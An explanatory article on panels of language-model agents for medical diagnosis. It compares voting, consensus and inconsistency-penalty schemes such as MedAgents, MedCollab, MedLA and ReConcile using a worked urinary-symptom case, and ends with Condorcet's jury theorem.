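# Panels of language-model agents for medical diagnosis: voting in rounds and reducing the weight of inconsistent agents

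## How a panel of language-model agents reaches a diagnosis

A diagnostic panel is several copies of a language model that work on one patient's case and settle on a joint diagnosis. A language model is software, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that writes text in reply to text. Each copy is called an agent, and the model they share is the backbone model. Each agent has its own instructions, most often a role prompt telling it to act as a particular kind of specialist, such as a cardiologist. The agents write opinions, read one another's, revise and vote, roughly as doctors do when a hospital team meets over a difficult case. Some panels add a checker, which scores the agents' arguments and reduces the influence of agents whose reasoning it finds unsupported or contradictory.

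Diagnosis is among the most studied uses of agents in medicine, according to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026). Whether a panel's consensus is more reliable than one model's answer is still disputed, partly because "consensus" can refer to several quite different procedures. The differences are easiest to see by following one patient through each procedure.

### One patient, one model

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes the case of a 27-year-old man who comes to an urgent care clinic after three days of pain when urinating. He and his girlfriend consistently use condoms, but he has just returned from a trip to Cancun, where he had unprotected sex with someone he met at a bar. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells, and a chemical test for them is positive, but the urine culture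 is negative. The correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium.

A language model working alone receives this text and writes a reply one word or word-piece at a time, usually picking each piece at random from the likely continuations. A setting called the temperature controls how much the picks vary, and the same model may reason and answer differently on a second run. The prompt may ask for only the letter of the answer, or for the reasoning first and then the letter, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Either way, the model makes one pass and nobody reviews the reply. The case contains distractions, and reasoning that starts from the mother's arthritis could well end at lupus, another autoimmune disease.

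A panel runs the same model on the case several times, each time with a different role prompt. The model might have the role of an infectious disease expert in one call and a urology expert in another. The role prompts add no medical knowledge, because every opinion comes from the same model with the same training. They change only the model's input, which developers hope will lead it to draw on different parts of its training.

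Panels usually run all their agents on one backbone model, but the panel in *ClinicalLab* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses different models for different roles. Some panels do more than comment on a finished case file. In MAI-DxO, the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), one model plays five medical personas who debate whether to ask the patient a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

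### The MedAgents procedure

Many later panels follow the pattern of *MedAgents*, which Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) presented as the first multi-agent framework in medicine. MedAgents has five steps.

The procedure begins with two model calls that choose the specialists. One takes the case and outputs five fields of medicine. The other takes the case and the answer options and outputs two more fields, whose specialists will examine the options. The prompt specifies five fields for the case, so most cases get five whether they need them or not. For a question about which membrane secretes the fluid around an embryo, the specialists included a dermatologist and an endocrinologist, and the endocrinology agent wrote that the question was not about endocrinology.

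Next, each of the five question specialists interprets the case without seeing the options or any other agent's text. The two option specialists then read the five analyses and go through the options one by one, so their opinions depend on what the question specialists wrote.

Next, a language model in the role of a medical assistant condenses all seven analyses into one report with a list of key knowledge and a combined analysis.

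The specialists discuss that report in rounds. In each round, every specialist reads the report and votes yes or no on whether it matches its own opinions. An agent that votes no also writes a proposed change. Another model call rewrites the report based on the proposals, and everyone votes again. The discussion stops when every agent votes yes. If they still disagree after five rounds, the latest version stands. A majority cannot override a dissenter, since a single no sends the report back. A careless agent has as much say as a careful one, which inconsistency penalties are designed to change.

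The voting prompt and formula that Tang and colleagues print include the report and the agent's specialty, but not the patient's case or the agent's own earlier analysis. A yes from the cardiology agent therefore means that the model, instructed to act as a cardiologist, finds nothing to object to in the report, which is much weaker support than a cardiologist reaffirming their own opinion.

Finally, a call in the role of decision maker receives the case, the options and the last report, and returns one letter.

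### Independent votes, informed votes and the chair

When a panel reports that its agents agree on a diagnosis, such as chlamydia, it may have reached that result in different ways. The agents may have voted independently, each before seeing any other agent's text. They may have voted after reading one another's arguments or a shared summary of them. Or they may never have voted on the diagnosis, and a final model call read the file and named the disease.

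Published descriptions often don't distinguish between the agents' independent votes, their votes after discussion, and the chair's decision. In MedAgents, only the chair formally decides the diagnosis, and the agents vote yes or no on the wording of the report. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, separated all three in a shortened version of the procedure. One call names three specialist roles. Three agents then analyse the question separately and each states an answer, which gives the independent votes. A coordinator call summarises the analyses in three to five sentences. Each agent reads that summary next to the opening of its own analysis and keeps or changes its answer, which gives a new set of votes. The chair reads the three revised positions and returns the letter of its chosen answer. In these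 runs, the chair's answer matched the most common vote after discussion on 90–99% of questions.

When three agents vote independently for chlamydia, each has worked through the case separately, although they share a backbone model and its blind spots. If they vote after reading a shared summary, all three votes may trace back to a single sentence in it. The tally is three to nil either way, so a reader who sees only the tally cannot tell whether the agents reached the diagnosis independently.

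Panels also differ in how they settle on a final answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which tested general rather than medical questions, reserves "consensus" for procedures in which agents refine one shared answer until enough of them accept it. The threshold may be more than half, more than 66%, or all of the agents. By this definition, MedAgents uses unanimous consensus with a time limit. Under "voting", agents choose among several answers. Depending on the rule, each agent casts one vote, ranks the answers, approves as many as it likes, or divides up to 25 points among them. In tests of the approval rule, agents often approved every answer, and 59% of debates ended without a decision.

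### Self-consistency, and what each approach costs

A developer who wants several opinions can get them without any discussion. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, puts the same question to the same model several times, with fresh reasoning each time, and takes the most common final answer. If the runs give answers a₁ to aₘ, the winner is the answer a with the largest value of

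Σᵢ 𝟙(aᵢ = a),

where 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If five runs on the man with painful urination gave chlamydia, lupus, chlamydia, syphilis and chlamydia, chlamydia would win with three votes. Wang and colleagues' reasoning was that mistakes tend to scatter over different answers, while sound lines of argument, however varied, tend to meet at the same one.

Weighting each answer by the probability that the model assigned to the text leading up to it made almost no difference. On a set of school mathematics problems, the weighted sum reached 74.1% accuracy and the plain count 74.4%, because the model (Google's PaLM, from 2022) assigned much the same probability to all of its lines of reasoning, good or bad. This suggests that unequal votes could help only if the weights came from something other than these raw probabilities.

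Self-consistency is the natural baseline for a panel because it also uses several calls per question. A panel that beats a single call may only have shown that more attempts are better than one. A fair comparison requires counting calls, and the number MedAgents uses depends on how the discussion goes. Assume Tang and colleagues' usual settings, with the five question specialists voting, as they do in the worked cases. If everyone votes yes at once, the panel uses 16 calls: two to choose the specialists, seven for analyses, one for the report, five for votes and one for the decision. If two agents object in the first round and everybody accepts the second version, two proposals, one rewrite and five new votes bring the total to 24. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured an average of 20.3 calls for MedAgents with five agents, which is between these two totals.

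| Procedure | Where the calls go | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One reply | 1 |
| Self-consistency, five runs | Five separate replies | 5 (6.0 in the measurement by Kim and colleagues) |
| One-round panel of three, Nguyen and colleagues | 1 choice of roles, 3 analyses, 1 summary, 3 revised votes, 1 decision | 9 |
| MDAgents, three agents | Depends on the difficulty of the case | 9.3 on average |
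| MedAgents, five agents | Depends on the number of rounds | 20.3 on average |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because an agent that reads other agents' work has more text to process. On English exam questions, the nine-call panel of Nguyen and colleagues read and wrote 1.4 to 1.7 times as many word-pieces as self-consistency with five runs. The five self-consistency runs can happen at the same time, but a panel must finish its analyses before it can write its report. Tang and colleagues reported that MedAgents took about 40 seconds per question and cost $1.41 per hundred questions, using 2023 models and prices.

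MDAgents, the system of Kim and colleagues, is meant to make extra model calls only for cases that need them. A moderator agent, acting as a general practitioner, grades each case as low, moderate or high in complexity. A low-complexity case goes to a single agent acting as a primary care doctor, whose answer is final. For a moderate case, a recruiter agent assembles a multidisciplinary team, which discusses the case for a limited number of rounds. If the team disagrees, the moderator reviews the discussion and sends feedback to each member. A high-complexity case goes through a sequence of teams, from initial assessment to final review, and each team passes a written report to the next. Low-, moderate- and high-complexity cases took 14.7, 95.5 and 226 seconds on average.

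How much this saves depends on how the moderator grades complexity. It graded 87% of questions about medical videos as low in complexity, but 64% of text-only questions as high. Most diagnostic panels receive their cases as text, and at most 36% of text-only questions went to a single agent.

### Exam questions and open diagnoses

Three collections of cases are often used to test these systems. MedQA, from Jin and colleagues, contains 12,723 English multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and practice exams, including a test set of 1,273. It also has larger sets from mainland China and Taiwan. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of de-identified records of adults admitted to the emergency department or intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The records include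 laboratory results, medication orders, diagnosis codes and clinical notes. *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database, reports that recent releases cover about 364,627 people. ClinicalBench, from Yan and colleagues, contains 1,500 real cases from top-grade Chinese hospitals, with ten cases for each of 150 diseases across 24 departments. Most of its tasks ask for a written answer.

An exam question makes diagnosis easier because it lists the correct answer among its options and its writer has already gathered the findings that matter. Yan and colleagues object that this is nothing like a clinic, where patients come without knowing what is wrong and nobody supplies a list of possible diagnoses. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen current models medical exam questions with and without the options, and had another model judge whether each free-text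 answer matched the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them.

Some of that drop probably comes from questions that no longer have a single clear answer once their options are removed. Another of Jin and colleagues' cases describes a man with signs of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves, and asks what is most likely associated with the cause. A mutation in the gene SOD1 is the clear choice among the options, but a doctor who couldn't see them could give several defensible answers. Even so, a drop of 31 points is too large to ignore when a developer reports a panel's MedQA score as diagnostic accuracy.

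Open diagnosis also disrupts how a panel works. The two option specialists in MedAgents have no options to examine. Counting votes requires judging whether two answers, such as "chlamydial urethritis" and "non-gonococcal urethritis", are the same. Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers for this reason, though they thought it could extend to free text given a good test of whether two answers agree. The diagnoses in MIMIC-IV are billing codes, up to 39 for one hospital stay, and Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into their order. A developer who scores a panel on these records must first choose which of the codes counts as the right answer.

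### Why developers expect panels to help

Developers hope first that a panel will draw on a wider range of knowledge. Tang and colleagues argue that role prompts can bring out medical expertise that a model acquired in training but that ordinary prompts fail to elicit. *Beyond the Individual* (2026), which presents a panel for taking in new patients, argues that one reader tends to settle on one view of a case, and that spreading the reasoning over independent specialists should counter this bias. Kim and colleagues note that hospitals assign complicated patients to teams, and cite research by Barnett and colleagues in which the pooled diagnoses of groups of physicians were more accurate than those of individual physicians, and more so as the groups grew. The analogy is weakest when a panel runs on one backbone model, because its agents share the same training, whereas physicians in a group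 went to different schools and saw different patients.

Developers also expect the agents to correct one another. In one of Tang and colleagues' worked cases, a 23-year-old student has monthly attacks of chest discomfort, breathlessness, shaking and sweating, and now avoids leaving home. The agents had to choose the best long-term medication from a list of options. The cardiology and neurology agents recommended citalopram, an antidepressant also used for anxiety. The pulmonology agent favoured propranolol, which slows the heart, and the psychiatry agent argued for quetiapine, an antipsychotic. The first report recommended citalopram together with propranolol, a combination that was not among the options. The cardiology and neurology agents voted against this, and the revised report recommended citalopram alone.

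Tang and colleagues offer this as an example of discussion correcting an error, and it did, but the report had introduced that error. None of the five analyses, as printed, proposes the combination, and a simple count of their recommendations would have favoured citalopram without any report or discussion. The psychiatry agent voted yes to a report that had dropped the agent's own suggestion, as one would expect when the vote takes no account of an agent's earlier analysis.

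The last argument for panels is that they leave a visible record. In the student's case, anyone can see where propranolol came in, which agents objected and what changed afterwards, and Tang and colleagues consider this more interpretable than an answer alone. However, according to *Within the MDT Room* (2026), clinicians can understand the output of many existing panels only by tracing what each agent considered and why it stressed one finding over another, so they end up following the agents' logic instead of their own way of working. The system in that paper shows the points on which agents conflict and the patient data they used, and keeps the full reasoning available for doctors who want more detail. Reading a full record takes time, since a MedAgents file for one patient holds at least seven analyses, a report and a round of votes.

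## How penalties reduce an inconsistent agent's influence

The panel described in *MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each agent's argument is sound, which MedAgents does not do. A model call in the role of verifier scores every argument. These scores determine which diagnoses stay under consideration and how much each agent's support counts when the panel chooses between them.

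### Recruiting specialists and structuring their arguments

A general practitioner agent reads the patient's complaint, history, physical examination and raw test findings. It scores the relevance of each of 23 specialist agents from 0 to 1, and the five highest-scoring agents join the panel. It also brings in examination agents for pathology, laboratory medicine and radiology, depending on which test results the file contains. The examination agents turn the raw results into structured reports. These reports and the original record are the evidence for all later steps.

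Each specialist then looks for at least one condition in its own field that passages in the evidence base support, and leaves the panel if it finds none. The endocrinology agent in a MedAgents discussion of embryonic membranes would probably have left at this point. But the check depends on the agent's own judgement. An endocrinology agent would easily find a condition in its field for the man with painful urination, because he has type 1 diabetes.

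The remaining specialists write up each diagnosis they propose in five parts. The format comes from the Issue-Based Information System, a scheme from 1970 for recording debates. For the same patient, an infectious disease agent might write:

- Issue: what explains three days of painful urination with white blood cells in the urine and a negative culture?
- Position: chlamydial infection of the urethra.
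- Argument: chlamydia inflames the urethra but does not grow in a routine urine culture, and the patient recently had unprotected sex.
- Evidence: the passages in the file that report the white cells, the negative culture and the trip to Cancun.
- Reference knowledge: medical statements that support the argument.

The reference knowledge comes partly from articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and partly from the backbone model. A position is valid only if the key claims in its argument link to at least one passage about the patient and at least one passage of medical knowledge. These claims are far easier to check than the free prose of a MedAgents analysis, because a reader can look up the linked passages. The check is weaker when the knowledge comes from the backbone model, since an error learned in training could then produce both the claim and its support.

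### The verifier's four-part score

The verifier gives each position four marks between 0 and 1, following a fixed rubric. Evidence support (ES) measures how well the patient's file backs the position, and knowledge support (KS) how well medical knowledge does. Plausibility (PS) is self-explanatory. Contradiction (CS) measures conflict with the file or with medical knowledge, so a high mark is bad. The overall score is

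V = (ES + KS + PS + (1 − CS)) / 4.

Zhan and colleagues' formula has an adjustable coefficient on each of its four parts. They start all the coefficients at 1 and give no rule for changing them, so the formula is a plain average. The panel accepts a position if V is at least 0.7 and drops it otherwise.

Contradiction is only one of four equal parts of V, so a position can pass even if the patient's file flatly contradicts it. With CS = 1 and full marks on everything else, V is 0.75. A sensible verifier would probably also lower the plausibility mark, but the formula doesn't require it. A position can also fail when nothing contradicts it. With marks of 0.5 for evidence, 0.6 for knowledge, 0.6 for plausibility and 0 for contradiction, V is 0.675.

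Zhan and colleagues ran the system on OpenAI's GPT-4o and do not name a separate model for the verifier, so GPT-4o presumably both wrote and graded the arguments.

### From accepted diagnoses to a chain of diseases

Most panels end with a single diagnosis or a ranked list. MedCollab links the accepted positions into chains, using an arrow where one disease leads to another and a plus sign where two exist side by side. One of the paper's examples is

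Trauma → Rib fracture → Haemothorax → Anaemia,

in which an injury breaks a rib, the break causes bleeding around the lung, and the bleeding causes anaemia. The panel builds many candidate chains from the accepted positions and picks the one with the highest score. To score a chain, it goes through the links one at a time. For each link, it takes every agent that proposed or supports it, multiplies the agent's current weight w by the verifier's score q for that link, and adds up the products:

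Score = Σ (over links) Σ (over supporting agents) w · q.

The verifier calculates q with the same four-part formula, except that plausibility now refers to the relation between the two diseases.

Because a chain's score is the sum of its link scores, longer chains have an advantage. Adding "→ Anaemia" to a chain that stopped at haemothorax can only raise the total, however weak the support for the extra link. With equal weights, three mediocre links with one supporter each score 0.72 apiece and total 2.16, more than one excellent link at 0.96. A single disease has no links and scores zero, so if the panel found only chlamydia in the man with painful urination, that correct answer would lose to any chain with a link that an agent supports.

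Zhan and colleagues write that the choice is subject to constraints on evidence coverage and contradiction. Such constraints could stop chains from growing without good reason, but they don't define them or include them in the scoring formula. Dividing the score by the number of links would be simpler. They also don't explain which disease in a chain becomes the primary diagnosis, which matters because their accuracy figures count only the primary diagnosis. In the trauma example, the rib fracture, the haemothorax and even the anaemia are candidates.

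### The inconsistency score and the new weights

After scoring the positions, the panel calculates an inconsistency score σ for each agent:

σ = 1 − (the mean of V over all the agent's positions).

The mean includes positions that failed the 0.7 threshold. σ mostly measures weak support, although Zhan and colleagues call it a measure of logical inconsistency. An agent whose one position flatly contradicts the file but has full marks otherwise gets a σ of 0.25. The agent with the thinly supported but uncontradicted position above gets 0.325, so it counts as more inconsistent. The verifier scores each position separately against the file and medical knowledge, and the formula doesn't compare an agent's positions with one another. An agent that proposes two diagnoses that cannot both be true therefore gets no penalty for the clash itself, and neither does an agent that reverses its opinion from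 one round to the next.

Every agent starts with a weight of 1. At each update, the panel multiplies the weight by an exponential penalty and then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ · exp(−0.8 σᵢ),  new wᵢ = w̃ᵢ / Σ w̃.

The constant 0.8 is the penalty coefficient λ. Before the division by the total, an agent with a σ of 0 keeps its whole weight, and one with a σ of 1 keeps 45% of it. The division scales all weights equally, so only the ratios between them matter. After one update, the ratio between the weights of two agents that started equal is exp(0.8 × the difference between their σ values). The rule has the form of a standard algorithm in learning theory, but it bases penalties on the verifier's opinion instead of on which advisers turned out to be wrong.

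The process stops when the chosen chain and the final diagnosis have stayed the same for two consecutive rounds, or after four rounds. MedCollab then writes a report from the accepted positions and the chosen chain. The weights do not affect which positions are accepted, so the report can include positions from an agent with a very low weight.

### A worked example

Suppose three agents remain on the panel for the man with painful urination. Two of them wrongly propose that his diabetes has led to an ordinary bacterial bladder infection. The third proposes diabetes alongside a chlamydial infection. Each chain has one link.

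Diabetes makes urinary infections more likely, and the pain and white cells both fit a bladder infection, but the negative culture counts against it. The verifier might give this diagnosis 0.8 for evidence, 0.9 for knowledge, 0.8 for plausibility and 0.62 for contradiction. The average is 0.72, with the contradiction score counted as 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. Suppose the chlamydia agent's work gets 0.96. For simplicity, assume that each agent's positions and its link all get the same score, and that the scores don't change between rounds. The two bladder-infection agents then have a σ of 0.28, and the chlamydia agent has a σ of 0.04.

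| Scoring | Weight of each bladder-infection agent | Weight of the chlamydia agent | Bladder-infection chain | Chlamydia chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.311 | 0.377 | 0.448 | 0.362 |
| Third | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.406 |
| Fourth | 0.265 | 0.471 | 0.381 | 0.452 |

At the first scoring, the wrong chain gets 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 and the right one gets 0.96, a ratio of 1.5. Each update then divides this ratio by exp(0.8 × 0.24), or about 1.21, so the right chain takes the lead only at the fourth scoring, after three updates.

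The stopping rule would probably end the process before then, because the wrong chain wins the first three scorings. The panel stops after the second scoring if "unchanged for two consecutive rounds" means the same result twice in a row, and after the third if it means two rounds without a change after the first result. Either way, it returns the bladder infection, although the verifier preferred chlamydia by a wide margin from the start.

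A larger difference in scores helps a lone agent only a little. The most extreme case with every position above the threshold is two agents at 0.70 against one at 1.00. The totals are then 1.40 and 1.00, and the lone agent takes the lead at the third scoring, which may be too late. With four agents at 0.72 against one at 0.96, the lone agent would need six updates to take the lead.

Penalties can correct the result when a panel is almost evenly split. If three agents with weights of 0.72 oppose two with weights of 0.96, the totals start at 2.16 and 1.92, and one update is enough to put the two agents' correct chain ahead. But penalties rarely let one careful agent overrule a careless majority.

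### Why the threshold matters more than the weights

If all of an agent's positions pass the threshold, their mean is at least 0.7, so σ is at most 0.3. One update therefore changes the ratio of two such agents' weights by a factor of at most exp(0.8 × 0.3) = 1.27. If the agents start with equal weights, and one has perfect arguments while the other barely passes, the weaker agent still has 79% as much weight as the stronger one after the update.

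The threshold has no such limit. In the worked example, lowering the bladder infection's score from 0.72 to 0.69 would remove it from the accepted positions, and the chlamydia chain would win at the first scoring. That difference of 0.03 would change the diagnosis immediately, while three rounds of penalties based on a difference of 0.24 would barely do so. Most of the panel's protection against a bad argument therefore depends on whether the verifier scores it below 0.7. If the verifier gives most arguments 0.75 or more, those arguments pass the filter and only the weights can reduce their influence.

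The weights have more effect on an agent with a mixture of accepted and rejected positions, because the rejected ones count towards its σ. This can penalise thoroughness. For example, one agent might propose only chlamydia, with a score of 0.96, while another proposes chlamydia with the same score and also lists gonorrhoea and trichomoniasis, which get 0.5 each, as possibilities worth excluding. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis, and MedCollab's own report has a section for it. The second agent has a σ of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the first, so after one update its support for chlamydia counts for 22% less, even though its argument for chlamydia is just as good.

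Zhan and colleagues report higher diagnostic accuracy for MedCollab than for the systems they compared it with. But their two published ablations remove whole components, and neither separates the effect of the weights from that of the threshold.

### The rule in the paper's first version

In the first version of their paper, Zhan and colleagues used a different update, which multiplies an agent's weight by (1 − λσ). They called this exponential too. A single update is linear in σ, but repeating it with the same σ shrinks the weight geometrically, which may be what they meant.

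The two rules nearly agree for small σ and diverge for large σ. With λ at 0.8, an agent with a σ of 1 keeps 20% of its weight under the first version's rule and 45% under the current one. For agents whose positions all pass the threshold, the largest possible separation after one update is 1.32 under the first version's rule and 1.27 under the current one. In the worked example, the first version's rule would shift the ratio by 1.25 per update instead of 1.21, and the chlamydia chain would take the lead at the third scoring instead of the fourth. The final diagnosis could therefore depend on which version of the formula a programmer used.

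A stronger penalty would make the system less sensitive to such details. Under the current rule, λ would have to be about 1.7, more than twice its actual value, for the chlamydia chain to lead at the second scoring. A larger λ would also make the panel depend more on the verifier, and a good agent would lose its influence faster if the verifier misjudged it.

### What happens between rounds

Zhan and colleagues call the procedure deliberation over several rounds, but they don't describe a step in which agents read one another's arguments and rewrite their own. They also ran every system at temperature 0, so a repeated call gives nearly the same reply.

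If the agents don't rewrite anything, the verifier receives the same arguments in each round and should give them about the same scores, so the later rounds only repeat the first penalty. After three updates, an agent's weight is proportional to exp(−2.4σ). A single update with a λ of 2.4 would give the same result with less computation. The worked example above assumes that the agents don't rewrite anything.

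If the agents do rewrite their arguments, σ can fall from one round to the next and the rounds serve a purpose. But an early penalty would persist, because each update multiplies the previous weight. An agent that had a σ of 0.4 in the first round and then repaired every argument perfectly would still have 27% less weight than an agent with perfect arguments from the start. That is reasonable if early mistakes predict later ones. However, a panel meant to let agents correct themselves would be penalising them for mistakes they had already corrected.

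If agents rewrite their answers, a final agreement may mean that one of them found a better argument, but if they don't, it reflects only changes in the weights.

### Repairing arguments in MedLA

*MedLA* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that revises an agent's weak argument without changing the agent's influence. The agents argue in syllogisms, each made of a general rule, a fact about the patient and a conclusion. For example, chlamydia causes white cells in the urine with a negative routine culture; this man has both findings; so chlamydia fits. Each agent links its syllogisms into a tree, with facts and rules at the ends of the branches and the final answer at the root.

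One agent extracts facts from the question and gathers relevant medical rules. Another splits the question into smaller ones, usually by considering whether to eliminate each answer option in turn. Several medical agents without fixed specialties then work in parallel, and each produces a tree. Next, a credibility agent rates the credibility of every unit in every tree as high, medium or low.

MedLA leaves units with a high or medium credibility label unchanged. The agents discuss those with a low label, exchanging and comparing trees and revising the flagged parts by adding or removing premises. The labels of the affected units are then due to be updated. Finally, MedLA merges all the trees into one and draws the answer from it. It uses no numerical weights at any stage.

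Suppose one agent's tree for the man with painful urination contains the rule that rheumatoid arthritis in a parent makes lupus the likely cause of urinary symptoms. In MedLA, the credibility agent should give that rule a low credibility label, and the agent would have to defend or drop it. If the agent dropped the rule, the lupus branch would lose its support, but the rest of the tree would remain. In MedCollab, the lupus position would probably score below 0.7, and the agent's σ would rise. This would reduce the weight of everything else the agent supported, including any good arguments.

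The checker's mistakes also have different consequences in MedLA and MedCollab. If MedLA's credibility agent gives a false unit a high label, the unit is locked and the agents don't discuss it. If the credibility agent gives a sound unit a low label, the other agents can defend it. In MedCollab, a sound position that the verifier scores too low disappears unless agents can rewrite it for the next round.

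MedLA's "logic trees" are less rigorous than the name suggests. Their units are blocks of text that a language model is prompted to write in this form, and no program checks that a conclusion follows from its premises. The credibility agent also relies on a language model's judgement, much like MedCollab's verifier. The tree does show exactly where agents disagree, so they can dispute a particular rule or fact instead of exchanging conclusions.

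### MedLA's own results

Ma and colleagues tested MedLA mainly on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. On MedDDx, a set of multiple-choice diagnosis questions in three grades of difficulty, MedLA averaged 44.3% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for the model alone. The gain was about 5 points on the easiest questions and 11 on the hardest, where the wrong options most resemble the right one. On the US questions from MedQA, MedLA reached 62.6% and the model alone reached 56.3%.

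The comparison with other panels is less reliable, because Ma and colleagues took most of the baseline results from an earlier paper. Their figures for majority voting, which works much like self-consistency, also vary within the paper. On MedQA, it scores 46.8% in the main comparison and 54.8% in the ablation. The lower figure is almost ten points below the single model's score, which would be strange for voting among answers from that same model.

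The ablation removes MedLA's parts one after another. In the table, accuracy on MedQA falls from 62.6% to 58.4% without the revision loop, to 57.3% when the credibility agent is also removed, and to 56.1% when ordinary step-by-step reasoning replaces the trees. Majority voting scores lowest, at 54.8%. By these figures, revision accounts for more of the gain than any other part. However, the accompanying text reports a loss of only 2.2 points from removing revision and describes the trees as the most important part, with a loss of 4.5 points. The two accounts can't both be right. The table supports the idea that repairing arguments helps most, whereas the text suggests that organising them well does.

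Ma and colleagues also tried stronger models on 60 questions from MedXpertQA, a harder exam-style collection. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 36.0% with MedLA and 21.3% without it. The difference is about nine questions, which is encouraging but imprecise. MedLA is also slow, taking 3,657 seconds on a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions, compared with 1,853 for majority voting and 2,793 for MedAgents.

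### Weights from stated confidence

A panel can also penalize agents without a checker. In *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), agents state their confidence in their own answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and these numbers serve as weights. The panel's three agents use ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 as backbone models. In each round, every agent reads the others' answers, explanations and confidence, then gives a new answer and confidence. The prompts also include a few human explanations that had previously persuaded the other models to correct a mistake. The discussion ends when all three agree or after three rounds.

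Language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so Chen and colleagues convert the stated numbers into weights that are further apart:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 to just under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

The answer with the largest total weight wins. If the scores of 0.96 and 0.72 in the worked example had been stated confidences, ReConcile's bands would have given the chlamydia agent a weight of 0.8 and the two bladder-infection agents 0.3 each. Chlamydia would then have won the first count by 0.8 to 0.6. MedCollab's smooth exponential gives agents with such scores similar weights, while ReConcile's bands immediately give them very different ones.

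The drawback of weighting by confidence is that a model can get a large weight just by being sure of itself, whereas a verifier at least examines the argument. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting by confidence raises the expected belief in the right answer over rounds, provided that confident answers are more often correct.

Weighting the votes had a small measured benefit in ReConcile, and none of the tests was medical. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the weighted vote scored 79.0% and a plain majority vote 77.1%, a difference of about two questions. Taking the most confident agent's answer scored 74.7%. Chen and colleagues chose the bands by comparing several sets of weights on the same kinds of questions they used for testing, and one of the other sets did equally well on StrategyQA. Replacing the three models with three copies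 of ChatGPT made a larger difference than the weighting, lowering the score from 79.0% to 72.2%.

The weights affect the result only when the agents disagree. By the third round, the ReConcile agents agreed on every question, so the weights could not change the result. The weighted vote's 79.0% accuracy matches the team's accuracy after the second round, when the agents still disagreed on some questions.

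### Other signals for weighting agents

Some medical panels take their weights from features of the text. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, describe a panel of five specialists that ranks diagnoses after several rounds of challenge and reply. An agent's first choice gets three points, its second two and its third one, and the panel multiplies these by a credibility weight. Before two adjustments, the formulas for the weight simplify to

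13.5n + 5ē + 20,

where n is the number of different diagnoses the agent proposed and ē is the average number of pieces of evidence for each. The agent gets the 20 only if its leading diagnosis has at least two pieces of evidence. The first adjustment multiplies the result by between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the length of the agent's text and how often it contains words such as "evidence", "guidelines" and "mechanism". The second caps each weight at twice the panel's median.

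Coburn and colleagues wanted to reward specialists who support their proposals over those who list many without evidence, but their formula can do the reverse. An agent with eight diagnoses and one piece of evidence for each gets 113, while an agent with two diagnoses and four pieces of evidence for each gets 67. MedCollab's σ would tend to have the opposite effect, because extra diagnoses with little evidence raise it. Coburn and colleagues' weight doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true or fits the patient, and none of their ablations tests the weights alone.

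A model can also judge the weights itself. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a deciding agent reads the top three diagnoses from each of ten specialists and is told not to take a simple majority. The prompt includes the rule that one relevant specialist "outweighs five irrelevant ones". The deciding agent can therefore adapt to the case, and in principle a lone correct specialist could win where it could not under MedCollab's arithmetic. But nobody can calculate how much influence each specialist had, or check that the model followed the rule.

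A cancer treatment panel in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) adjusts each agent's preferences for its stated confidence and the number of concerns it documents. It then calculates Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. If W is 0.7 or lower, the system gives the discordant agents feedback before the next round, up to a limit of three rounds. The system selects these agents because they disagree with the others, regardless of the quality of their arguments. In the example of the man with painful urination, a rule like this would pick out the chlamydia agent.

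## What theory says about voting, weights and discussion

Most arguments for taking a vote still rest on a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785.

### Independent votes

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives that look equally likely at the start. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the group grows, the accuracy of the majority rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

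Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any one of the three may be the one that errs. The majority is right in both situations, so its accuracy is 78.4%. For an odd number n of agents, the general formula is

P = Σ (k from (n+1)/2 to n) C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

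where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. Five agents at 70% reach 83.7%. At 80% each, thirteen voters are enough to pass 99%, according to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*.

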